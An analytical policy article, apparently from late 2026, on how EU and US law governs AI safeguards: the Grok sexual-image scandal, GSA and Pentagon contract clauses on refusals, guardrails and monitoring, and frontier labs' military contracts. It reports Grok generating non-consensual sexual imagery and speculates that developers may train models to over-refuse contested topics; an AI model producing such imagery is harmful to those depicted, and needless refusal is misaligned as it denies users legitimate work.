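The EU already had an applicable law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their services. "Systemic risk" is broader here than in the AI Act and includes the spread of illegal content. Article 34 contains the duty to assess these risks, and Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to mitigate them (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

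The Commission opened a proceeding over Grok in January 2026 and had not finished it by early December. Vergnolle's analysis suggests that the Commission has a good case. X has published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them, and in one it classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system that the reports should have covered, though X might argue that it is a separate service because xAI offers it in three variants.

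Even a strong case under the Digital Services Act can take years. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta over scam advertisements in April 2024 and published preliminary findings on 3 December 2026. If the Grok case moves at the same pace, X will receive preliminary findings in the late summer of 2028. X can then reply before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

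### The EU's ban on systems that make such images

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act did not mention these images, but the member states' governments added a ban in March 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

The text is in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which adds two practices to the AI Act's list of prohibitions. One concerns realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material. In both cases, a provider may not place an AI system on the market if producing such material is its intended purpose. A general-purpose product like Grok falls under a second test, which has two parts:

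- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent it and correct misuse that people observe or report.

A provider violates the ban only if both conditions are met. It can therefore keep a powerful image generator on sale as long as its safeguards are good enough. People who use a system violate the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making the forbidden material.

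This ban is the most specific safeguard requirement in the AI Act. It names the output that safeguards have to prevent, whereas Article 55 leaves the provider to work out which risks matter and how much mitigation is enough. The ban also applies to small companies whose models were trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. The recitals in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list possible measures, including refusal training, content filters, cleaning the training data and detecting abuse. Under the recitals, investigators and red teams (testers who try to make a system fail) may generate child abuse material where national law gives them a defence.

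It is still uncertain how effective a filter has to be. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but according to the recital they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent it or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If a filter misses one attempt in 10,000 and users make a million attempts a day, the system still produces 100 illegal images every day. A provider would consider that a sufficient reduction, but the people depicted would not accept that the filter reliably prevents the material. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

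The ban also does not cover all the kinds of images involved in the scandal. It excludes realistic pictures of a partly nude person if no intimate parts or sexual acts are visible, so it often will not cover a fake picture of an adult colleague in a bikini. The restriction X announced in January was stricter than the EU's rule on this point. If X relaxed that restriction, the Commission might have to rely on the Digital Services Act.

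The maximum fine for breaching the EU ban on AI nudification tools is €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, more than for any breach of the duties on general-purpose models. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) describes national authorities as the main enforcers. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament have complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lack a proper framework to enforce it. The lack of a framework is a problem for cases against small "nudify" apps, but it should not protect Grok, whose provider also developed the underlying model and which a very large platform has integrated. The AI Office alone supervises systems that meet either condition.

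Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. She is right about speed, since a new prohibition doesn't make the Commission act faster. But the ban covers Grok as an AI system whether or not Grok belonged in X's risk reports, which the Commission has yet to decide. The ban does not cover the images from January because it did not apply until December.

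### The US response to the same images

The federal Take It Down Act, enacted in May 2025 before the scandal, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces the removal duty. X has to comply as a platform, but the Act does not require xAI to stop Grok from generating the images. Victims also have to find an image before they can request its removal.

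That left the state attorneys general to deal with the generator itself. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January 2026 and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). The suits allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Associated Press, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). If the states can prove that, xAI will find it hard to blame the images on users who broke its rules. The same evidence would help the AI Office, since a feature designed for nudity makes abuse more foreseeable.

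xAI has tried to put the responsibility on users. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, the first case of its kind, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes. Both can be at fault. The EU's ban treats them that way, with one rule for people who use a system to make the material and another for providers whose safeguards are inadequate.

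| Law | Whom it binds | What they must do | When an authority can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms, such as X | Assess risks and mitigate them | As soon as the assessment or mitigation is inadequate |
| AI Act ban | Providers of AI systems, and people who misuse them | Providers: keep such material from being a foreseeable result, or have adequate safeguards | As soon as an unsafe system is on the market |
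| Take It Down Act | People who publish images, and platforms that host them | Not publish; remove within 48 hours of a request | After publication, or after a platform ignores a request |
| State consumer law | Any business that deals with the public | Not mislead or treat consumers unfairly | Usually after harm or a false claim |

### Where the two sides agree

EU and US authorities want much the same filters to protect the public from this kind of output. Support in the US is bipartisan. Most of the attorneys general suing over ChatGPT are Republicans, and the two suing over Grok are Democrats. A filter that reliably stopped Grok from generating undressed images of real people would satisfy the EU's ban, leave X with fewer images to take down, and give the states much less to sue over in future.

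EU and US rules differ on when a developer must have a filter for harmful outputs. If a start-up released an image generator with no filter and an honest warning that people could abuse it, an EU authority could order it off the market before anyone had made an image. In the US, the warning would defeat most deception claims. A state could argue that the product was unfair because it was likely to cause injury, but this would be much easier to prove once there were victims. The Take It Down Act would apply only when somebody published an image.

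The difference is smaller in practice than in the legal text. The EU's duty to mitigate was in force throughout the Grok scandal but did not prevent it. A US court can also impose a duty that applies before the next injury, for example by ordering OpenAI to change how ChatGPT responds to vulnerable users. But that order would not bind Google or xAI, whereas an EU rule covers every competitor from the same day, so OpenAI has a fair point when it complains about rules for one company.

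Liability has its own advantage in that it can cover harms nobody foresaw. The eight states could sue over chatbots that flatter people into delusions without waiting for a legislature to write a rule about them. The EU's ban covers only the two kinds of material it names, and the AI Act's broader duty to mitigate covers only systemic risks from the most capable models.

The EU's revised product liability directive, which expressly covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It will let people claim compensation for injuries from defective software, including medically recognised psychological harm. Fines under the AI Act's ban don't compensate injured people, because the money the AI Office collects goes into the EU budget.

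## Safeguards in civilian US government contracts

The federal government's rules for the models it buys grew out of a concern about political bias. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes both principles.

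The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan and not to slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. An agency speechwriter could therefore use a model to draft a one-sided defence of a policy.

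Neither principle mentions refusals, and a model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent has not stated a falsehood or taken a political side. But some refusals might breach the second principle. If a model wrote jokes about one party's voters but refused to write them about the other's, an agency could reasonably call that a partisan judgment, though it would still have to show that the developer intended it.

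The order binds agencies, which pass its requirements on to vendors through contracts. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) followed it in December 2025 with a memorandum, M-26-04, on applying the principles. Before buying a model, an agency needs enough information from the vendor to judge whether the model complies. The General Services Administration (GSA), the civilian purchasing agency, spelled out what that might involve in a draft contract clause. On request, a vendor would supply:

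- system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's tests and limitations, or something equivalent
- the testing methods it uses to find and correct breaches of the principles
- the biases it knows about, including commercial ones such as advertising

GSA asked for "existing commercial documentation", so a large developer could have met much of this by sending what it already publishes.

### The March draft

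GSA released that draft on 6 March 2026 and planned to add it within weeks to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts agencies use to buy commercial products. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the release followed the government's public break with Anthropic. The clause, numbered 552.239-7001, covered much more than political bias.

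GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) contained two terms that bear directly on safeguards. One gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. This would have overridden the developer's usage policy and made it hard for a vendor to cut off an agency that broke that policy. Under the other, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's or developer's discretionary policies. GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights.

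A food-safety agency planning inspections might ask a model how someone could contaminate a milk tanker with botulinum toxin. A filter would probably block the question. If no law requires the filter, it is the developer's own choice, so the March draft would have required the vendor to let the request through. The model might still refuse because of its training, and the vendor could have left that refusal in place, even though it reflected the same policy as the filter.

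The exception for retraining could have mattered a great deal, since OpenAI's Daybreak tests suggest that removing filters alone does little to make a model carry out advanced hacking requests. An agency that wanted such work done would have had to negotiate a government version separately. Under the draft, the government would own any modifications a vendor made for it, including those from fine-tuning. The vendor would have to reserve the customised model for the government and normally delete it when the contract ended. These terms are a sensible precaution for a model retrained to refuse less, because they would prevent the vendor from selling it to anyone else.

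GSA did not define "discretionary". A refusal that the law requires presumably isn't discretionary, so a vendor could have kept its filters against child sexual abuse material. A filter that a developer has promised in its published framework under California's SB 53 is harder to classify, because the developer chose to make the promise but is then legally required to keep it.

The draft would also have limited monitoring through an "eyes off" rule, which restricted human review of the government's prompts and the model's outputs to what was strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. Vendors could not have used this data to improve their models, so if a federal employee discovered a jailbreak, the developer could not have trained a better filter on the conversation. The government has good reason to want such limits, since prompts from a tax or immigration office can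 contain people's private files, but the limits also make it harder for a developer to notice misuse by insiders.

The same draft required vendors to warn the government when a change weakened a system's safety guardrails, and it let the government test the system for safety. A contract can ask for both fewer refusals and intact guardrails without contradiction. For example, an agency might want a model that answers every lawful question from its staff but ignores malicious instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document.

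Vendors had to make "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles on political bias. GSA left out the order's exception for judgments that the user requests or can see, so on paper its version was stricter than the order. If an agency terminated a contract for cause because the vendor had failed to follow the principles, the vendor would owe the reasonable costs of taking the model out of use, with no cap. Other terms allowed only American AI systems and required vendors to disclose whether they had configured a system to meet foreign rules.

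### What contractors objected to

Contractors first had two weeks to respond to GSA's proposed AI clause. On 13 March, Crowell & Moring warned in *AI for Government* (2026) that they had seven days left. GSA then extended the deadline to 3 April, according to *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026).

The law firm Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* warned that the government's right to unrestricted use could override the safety and ethical guardrails that developers build into their systems. The warning was fair for filters and usage policies but less so for trained refusals, which the draft did not require vendors to remove.

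Ward & Berry also objected that the draft made prime contractors, the companies that sign the contract with the government, responsible for the model developer's compliance. Many prime contractors resell or build on other companies' models, and they typically cannot see or control the training data or the development process. For example, a small firm that sells an agency a document-search tool built on Gemini has no practical way to check how Google trained the model or to make Google change it.

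GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August, according to its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The draft renamed the clause "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems" and brought its contents closer to that narrower title. It removed both the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

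Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists other concessions, including protection for trade secrets, a cap on decommissioning costs, and a written notice with a chance to fix the problem before the government could terminate for cause. Another, described in the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, replaced the rule that allowed only American systems with a requirement that vendors maximise their use of models from companies incorporated in the US and subject to US law.

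But the June draft kept the unbiased AI principles. It also required the prime contractor to "flow down" the draft's terms, meaning impose them on other companies in the supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) note in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these companies included developers and operators that might have no part in the government's contract.

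The summer's comments concentrated on those two points. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that companies which only integrate or use a model cannot guarantee its neutrality. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but called the flow-down duties unworkable for the developers of open-weight models (PSC, 2026). A company that downloads a model often has no contract with the developer to which it could add the government's terms. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir also objected to the principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

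### The final text

GSA issued the final clause in late September through memorandum RGO-2026-01, using a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulation without first amending it. GSA (2026) tells its buying staff to follow the text of such deviations rather than the codified regulation. The clause took effect on 19 October, but contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage contracts, could use it immediately and add it to existing contracts at their discretion. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or goes through formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. GSA has not set a date for the rulemaking.

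The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, agent, AI-enabled document tool or similar product whose model processes government data. It does not apply to models that a contractor uses only internally. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, published on 13 October, adds that a vendor has 72 hours to report a material violation to the contracting officer.

Where the clause applies, it takes precedence over conflicting terms in the vendor's policies, terms of service and click-wrap agreements (which users accept by clicking a button). If an agency employee clicks "I agree" on terms that let the vendor use government data in ways the clause forbids, those uses are still forbidden. But the clause displaces only conflicting terms. A usage policy that bans writing malware doesn't conflict with a rule about who may see government data, so signing the contract doesn't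 by itself free the agency from that policy.

The final text keeps the duty to warn about weaker safeguards. According to Will, a vendor must notify the government within seven calendar days of any "material change that materially increases" bias in the outputs, decreases safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model perform worse or less truthfully. If a developer retrained a model so that it stopped refusing questions about explosives, the vendor would have to report it. The vendor might also have to report a new filter that blocked enough ordinary work to make the system perform materially worse. Because both the change and its effect must be material, small adjustments to filters are probably exempt, and the vendor makes the first judgement about what counts as small.

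The vendor must tell the agency about the change but doesn't need its permission. An agency could be using a model with weaker guardrails for several days before it finds out. By contrast, the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to finish a new assessment before certain changes go live.

The government may also run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. In the March draft, GSA reserved the right to keep its benchmarks secret, even from a vendor whose model had failed them. This secrecy prevents developers from training a model to pass a particular test, but it also makes a failure hard to contest or correct.

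GSA's June draft let the government suspend use of a model until the vendor had dealt with any performance problems. The final text is less favorable to vendors because it allows suspension "at any time".

The cap on decommissioning costs is 25% of the value of the affected order. If an agency terminates a $4 million order for cause, the vendor owes at most $1 million for removing the model, even if the agency spends $3 million moving its work to another system. The cap helps small resellers most, because under the March draft one contract could have exposed them to unlimited costs. It also means a vendor offering a nearly free trial risks almost nothing under this term, however expensive its model is to remove.

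| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for any lawful government purpose | Yes | Removed | Not restored |
| Ban on refusals based on the vendor's policies | Yes, but no retraining | Removed | Not restored |
| Unbiased AI principles | "Commercial efforts" to follow both | Kept | Mostly replaced by "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy |
| Notice of weaker guardrails | Seven days | Seven days | Seven days |
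| Suspension of the model | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | Same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | No cap | Capped | At most 25% of the order |
| Companies covered besides the prime contractor | Any company that provides, operates or licenses the system | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |

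In the last row, GSA adopts a suggestion from Nvidia's Bruce Andrews, who had written that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". Prime contractors also no longer have to pass rules on foreign control down to the suppliers of fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. The exemption does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights, which include many of the best-known downloadable models.

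### May a vendor keep its refusals?

GSA's standard clause almost certainly allows a model sold to a civilian agency to refuse some requests. GSA removed the ban on refusals in June, and neither Will nor the Wiley alert lists its return among the changes between the June draft and the final text. A law firm that advises contractors is unlikely to have missed that change. The duty to report weaker guardrails also makes little sense unless GSA expects the models it buys to have guardrails. The developer's filter may therefore block a food-safety agency's questions about botulinum toxin, and the standard clause does not require the vendor to switch the filter off.

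The clause's new wording on accuracy gives officials only a weak argument against safeguards that block answers. Vendors must make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model "to respond to user prompts seeking factual information". Read very literally, this could be a duty to answer, and it mentions training, which the March draft did not address. But the sentence adapts the executive order's requirement to be truthful *in responding*, which concerns the quality of the answers a model gives. A vendor could also argue that blocking a few dangerous topics is consistent with reasonable efforts.

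An agency that dislikes a model's refusals has simpler options. It may test for any factor it likes, so it can count the refusals and then suspend the model or buy a different one. It can also negotiate for fewer refusals in a particular order, perhaps through a programme for vetted users like those OpenAI and Anthropic run for security professionals. The final clause lets the vendor decline, but a vendor that wants the sale may well agree.

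The clause is less clear about monitoring. It now defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used the model and that reveals how the government works or supports an inference about its nonpublic activities. The definition resembles a test proposed by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University. Under her test, information could need protection even if no single record revealed anything. For example, a hundred harmless questions about one bank might together reveal an investigation.

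Developers look for misuse in patterns of requests, such as a series that seem innocent one at a time. The final text allows companies that provide security and similar services to access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A developer that wanted to examine an agency's prompts for misuse would probably have to argue that this was part of providing the service securely.

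### What still worries the critics

Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Tillipman greeted the removal of most of the language on unbiased AI with "Hallelujah". She said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. No developer can promise that a model will always be truthful, and the parties to a contract need a way to tell whether one of them has breached it.

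GSA could not drop the principles completely because the executive order still binds the agencies GSA buys for. The final clause no longer lists the principles, but vendors must still provide related documents and testing methods on request. Vendors therefore have to consult the order to find out what they are expected to test.

The right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" has attracted the most criticism. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports testing models for bias but does not know what this phrase means. She fears that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the company whose model produced it. Suppose an agency asks a model for a history of federal housing loans, and the answer includes a paragraph on racial discrimination. One official might think the history incomplete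 without that paragraph, while another might count it as unsolicited ideology. The vendor cannot tell from the clause which view the testers will take.

This uncertainty could lead to more refusals. A cautious developer might train the government's model to give short answers on contested subjects or to decline to discuss them, because a model that avoids a subject is unlikely to fail a test for volunteering opinions about it. The duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy gives developers a reason not to do this, but omissions are harder to detect than controversial statements.

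Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, expects the "really scaled-back version" to do much less harm than the earlier drafts. He still thinks an agency could interpret the accuracy requirement broadly to "force the hand of a vendor" for political reasons. The power to suspend a model at any time makes such pressure more credible, because the agency would not have to prove a breach first. However, a government customer can usually stop using a product it dislikes even without this clause.

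The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, sees many improvements but thinks several parts of the clause could still keep companies out of the government market.

### The Pentagon's version of the same principles

On 20 October, the day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon issued its own guidance on the executive order. In a memorandum to the military's purchasing officials, John Tenaglia, who heads defence pricing and contracting policy, said they must comply with the order and the OMB memorandum but could adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

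Harper describes three templates attached to the memorandum. The office that needs the model uses the first to choose how much transparency to require. The second is standard language for inviting bids, and it lists the documents vendors must submit. The third is language for the contract's description of the work, and it makes the principles enforceable against the winning bidder.

The Pentagon has given its buyers pre-written contract terms for two principles that GSA had just cut from most of its clause. A developer could sell the same model to a civilian agency under a contract that requires reasonable efforts towards accuracy, and to the Army under one that sets out both principles by name.

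The guidance addresses one of the contractors' complaints by acknowledging that how much information is available depends on the vendor's role in the supply chain and its relationship with the developer. A reseller might therefore satisfy a military buyer with less evidence than OpenAI or Google would have to provide, although a problem in the model would be the same whoever sold it.

These templates deal with bias and documentation. In June, GSA gave up the right to use models for every lawful purpose, which the Pentagon has pursued through a separate policy.

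## Safeguards in US military contracts

The Pentagon's policy comes from a memorandum on AI strategy that Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued on 9 January 2026. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes the passage on purchasing, which requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth told the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July.

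Such a clause changes only the written rules. If a military unit had legal authority to break into an enemy's air-defence network, the clause would let it use a model for the operation even if the developer's usage policy forbade hacking. But the model might still refuse to help because of its training.

Another passage of the memorandum does cover training, but it is about political bias. Defense One (2026) quotes its ban on models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". Hegseth also gave the Pentagon's AI office 90 days to develop benchmarks for a model's objectivity, a deadline that one critic quoted by R Street called unrealistic for such a difficult problem.

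### Why the Pentagon wanted the clause

Hegseth's main reason was speed. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the military must have the latest frontier models within 30 days of their public release, and that the memorandum is partly a response to China's military build-up. A standard clause suits that timetable because the Pentagon could hardly negotiate new exceptions with each developer every time a model came out.

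Hegseth acknowledged that moving fast has risks, but held that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The memorandum also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive oversight requirements, including testing.

*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the memorandum, objects that this makes oversight "a negotiable exception". It adds that the any-lawful-use clause shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. The two changes are worse together, because a department that takes over risk from its vendors needs those tests more.

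### How far the Pentagon has carried out the order

OpenAI accepted similar wording in February, well before the deadline, and Google reportedly agreed to comparable terms. It is harder to tell whether the rest of the department has followed. The contract templates Pentagon buyers received in October implement the president's order on political bias but not Hegseth's order on lawful use, according to Harper. There is no public count of contracts containing the clause.

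Hegseth's order covers "any" contract for AI services, which could include contracts the Pentagon had already signed. But a buyer normally needs the vendor's consent to change the usage terms of an existing contract. Anthropic, which had a contract from 2025, did not consent.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, requires national-security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end their contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against these policies. Exceptions can last no more than a year.

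This goes further than an "any lawful use" clause because it covers technical safeguards as well as written terms. A developer that can tighten a filter remotely can also degrade the model for its users.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The most detailed public terms are in OpenAI's statement *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026), which covers the use of its models on classified networks. The contract lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. It limits certain uses, mainly by referring to existing law and policy.

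OpenAI gave up much less on the technical side. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the set of safeguards it runs with the model. OpenAI provides the model only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's own computer. It can run and update its classifiers, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system. The company also says it isn't supplying a "guardrails off" model.

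The published wording doesn't require OpenAI to let through a lawful request that a filter blocks. This is nearly the opposite of GSA's March draft for civilian agencies, which would have banned refusals based on a vendor's own policies.

OpenAI's statement warrants caution because the company published only extracts of the contract, and the words "full discretion" come from its own description, not from the contract language it quotes. The statement also predates the president's June memorandum. OpenAI's right to update its classifiers is hard to reconcile with a rule that no company may materially modify a military system without approval. The parties could treat most updates as immaterial. OpenAI could instead ask for approval each time, but then it would no longer have full discretion.

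### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 the news site The Intercept published contract documents obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The documents cover agreements that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes that included logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". All four agreements provide for the company and the military to exchange information.

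Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that an updated OpenAI contract, labelled P00003, went beyond permission to use a model and sought a special version with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of a version of the contract called P00003.

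OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company rejected that wording, the department agreed to remove it, and the signed contract does not contain it. He said The Intercept appears to have received an earlier draft that the department had proposed.

The government's account changed as The Intercept asked questions:

1. The Intercept had requested only final, executed contracts and asked the Pentagon to leave out drafts. The Pentagon released P00003 in response, with no marking to show that it was a draft.
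2. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version.
3. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
4. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant at the Pentagon, then suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the executed contract. The Pentagon, like OpenAI, now says that the document was a draft.

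OpenAI's explanation is possible, since a draft and a final version can have the same label and a records office can release the wrong file. But it would mean the Pentagon made two mistakes, releasing the document and then confirming it. OpenAI's public statement does not settle the matter either. OpenAI announced its classified agreement three weeks after the 6 February signatures, so the extracts it published may come from a later text. The Pentagon could resolve the dispute by releasing the executed version of P00003 with the relevant passage unredacted.

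Both sides accept that the Pentagon asked for the wording. The request shows that at least some officials understood an any-lawful-use clause would not be enough to get the model they wanted. Their concern was reasonable, because a military doctor who asks how a nerve agent affects the body, or an engineer who asks how to store explosives safely, may run into refusals intended for the public.

"Minimal" might have required OpenAI to remove only mistaken refusals, like the doctor's, or to make the model answer almost everything. OpenAI's promise not to supply a model with its "guardrails off" would rule out the most extreme reading, but would still allow a model retrained to refuse less, with filters around it. OpenAI already sells something similar to vetted security professionals through Daybreak.

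### Google, xAI and Anthropic

Google's terms appear to give the government more influence over technical safeguards. According to press reports that rely on unnamed sources, Google agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, and its contract gives it no veto over lawful government operations. If the reports are accurate, Google agreed to what OpenAI says it refused. The reports do not make clear whether "help" could include retraining a model, or whether Google may decline a particular request. Reading the contract could resolve these questions, but in September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce the classified-network contracts of Google, xAI and Anthropic.

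Less is known about xAI. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes a plan, which Hegseth announced at SpaceX, to integrate models like Grok into the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks. If the Pentagon followed its order, xAI's contract for that work lets the military use Grok for any lawful purpose. It is unclear whether xAI or the Pentagon controls the filters.

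Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, even where the law allowed them. In February, when the Pentagon was pressing the company to drop these limits, Grantham-Philips reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a designation that an appeals court upheld in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

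Anthropic's two limits are usage limits, which OpenAI argues are a weaker form of protection than technical guardrails. OpenAI claims that other laboratories have "reduced or removed" technical guardrails for national-security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI is a competitor defending its own deal, but its point about usage limits is sound, because a developer that cannot observe classified work may never learn that a customer has broken a written rule. A technical filter may stop a forbidden request without anyone having to report it, but it may also miss surveillance that an agency has divided into ordinary-looking data queries.

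| Developer | Limits on use | Control of technical safeguards | Basis for what is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with limits on domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons | OpenAI says it has "full discretion" | Contract extracts and a statement from OpenAI; an FOIA document whose status is in dispute |
| Google | Reportedly no veto over lawful operations | Reportedly helps adjust settings and filters on request | Unnamed sources for these terms; redacted papers for the 2025 agreement |
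| xAI | Any lawful use, if the Pentagon followed its own order | Unclear | Redacted papers for the 2025 agreement; announcements about classified use |
| Anthropic | Insisted on no mass domestic surveillance and no fully autonomous weapons | Not the main subject of the dispute | Public statements by the parties; redacted papers for the 2025 agreement |

### What "lawful" leaves open on autonomous weapons

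An any-lawful-use clause does not permit anyone to commit a war crime or to tap an American's phone without the legally required court order. It also means that a vendor cannot object to a lawful mission merely because it disapproves. The clause settles much less where the law is silent, or where the Pentagon wrote the rule and can change it.

Autonomous weapons are the clearest example. The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, but that it can then operate without manual control.

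A commander might therefore send a drone into a defined area to find and attack tanks without further human approval. That could comply with the directive, but the drone would be an autonomous weapon under Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, whose definition covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated. A ban like the one Anthropic wanted would presumably have kept Claude out of such a drone, while a plain any-lawful-use clause would not keep any model out.

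OpenAI's contract limits the use of its system in autonomous weapons, but the limit depends on the same policy. The department may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". If the directive requires human judgement about deploying a weapon but not human control of each attack, the limit might not prevent the drone from using OpenAI's model.

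OpenAI relies on technical arrangements to fill the gap. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the device, which its cloud-only contract does not allow. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its signal, but less so for a weapon with a reliable connection or a cloud model that chooses targets before launch. In those last two cases, OpenAI would have to depend on its filters and staff to detect such use.

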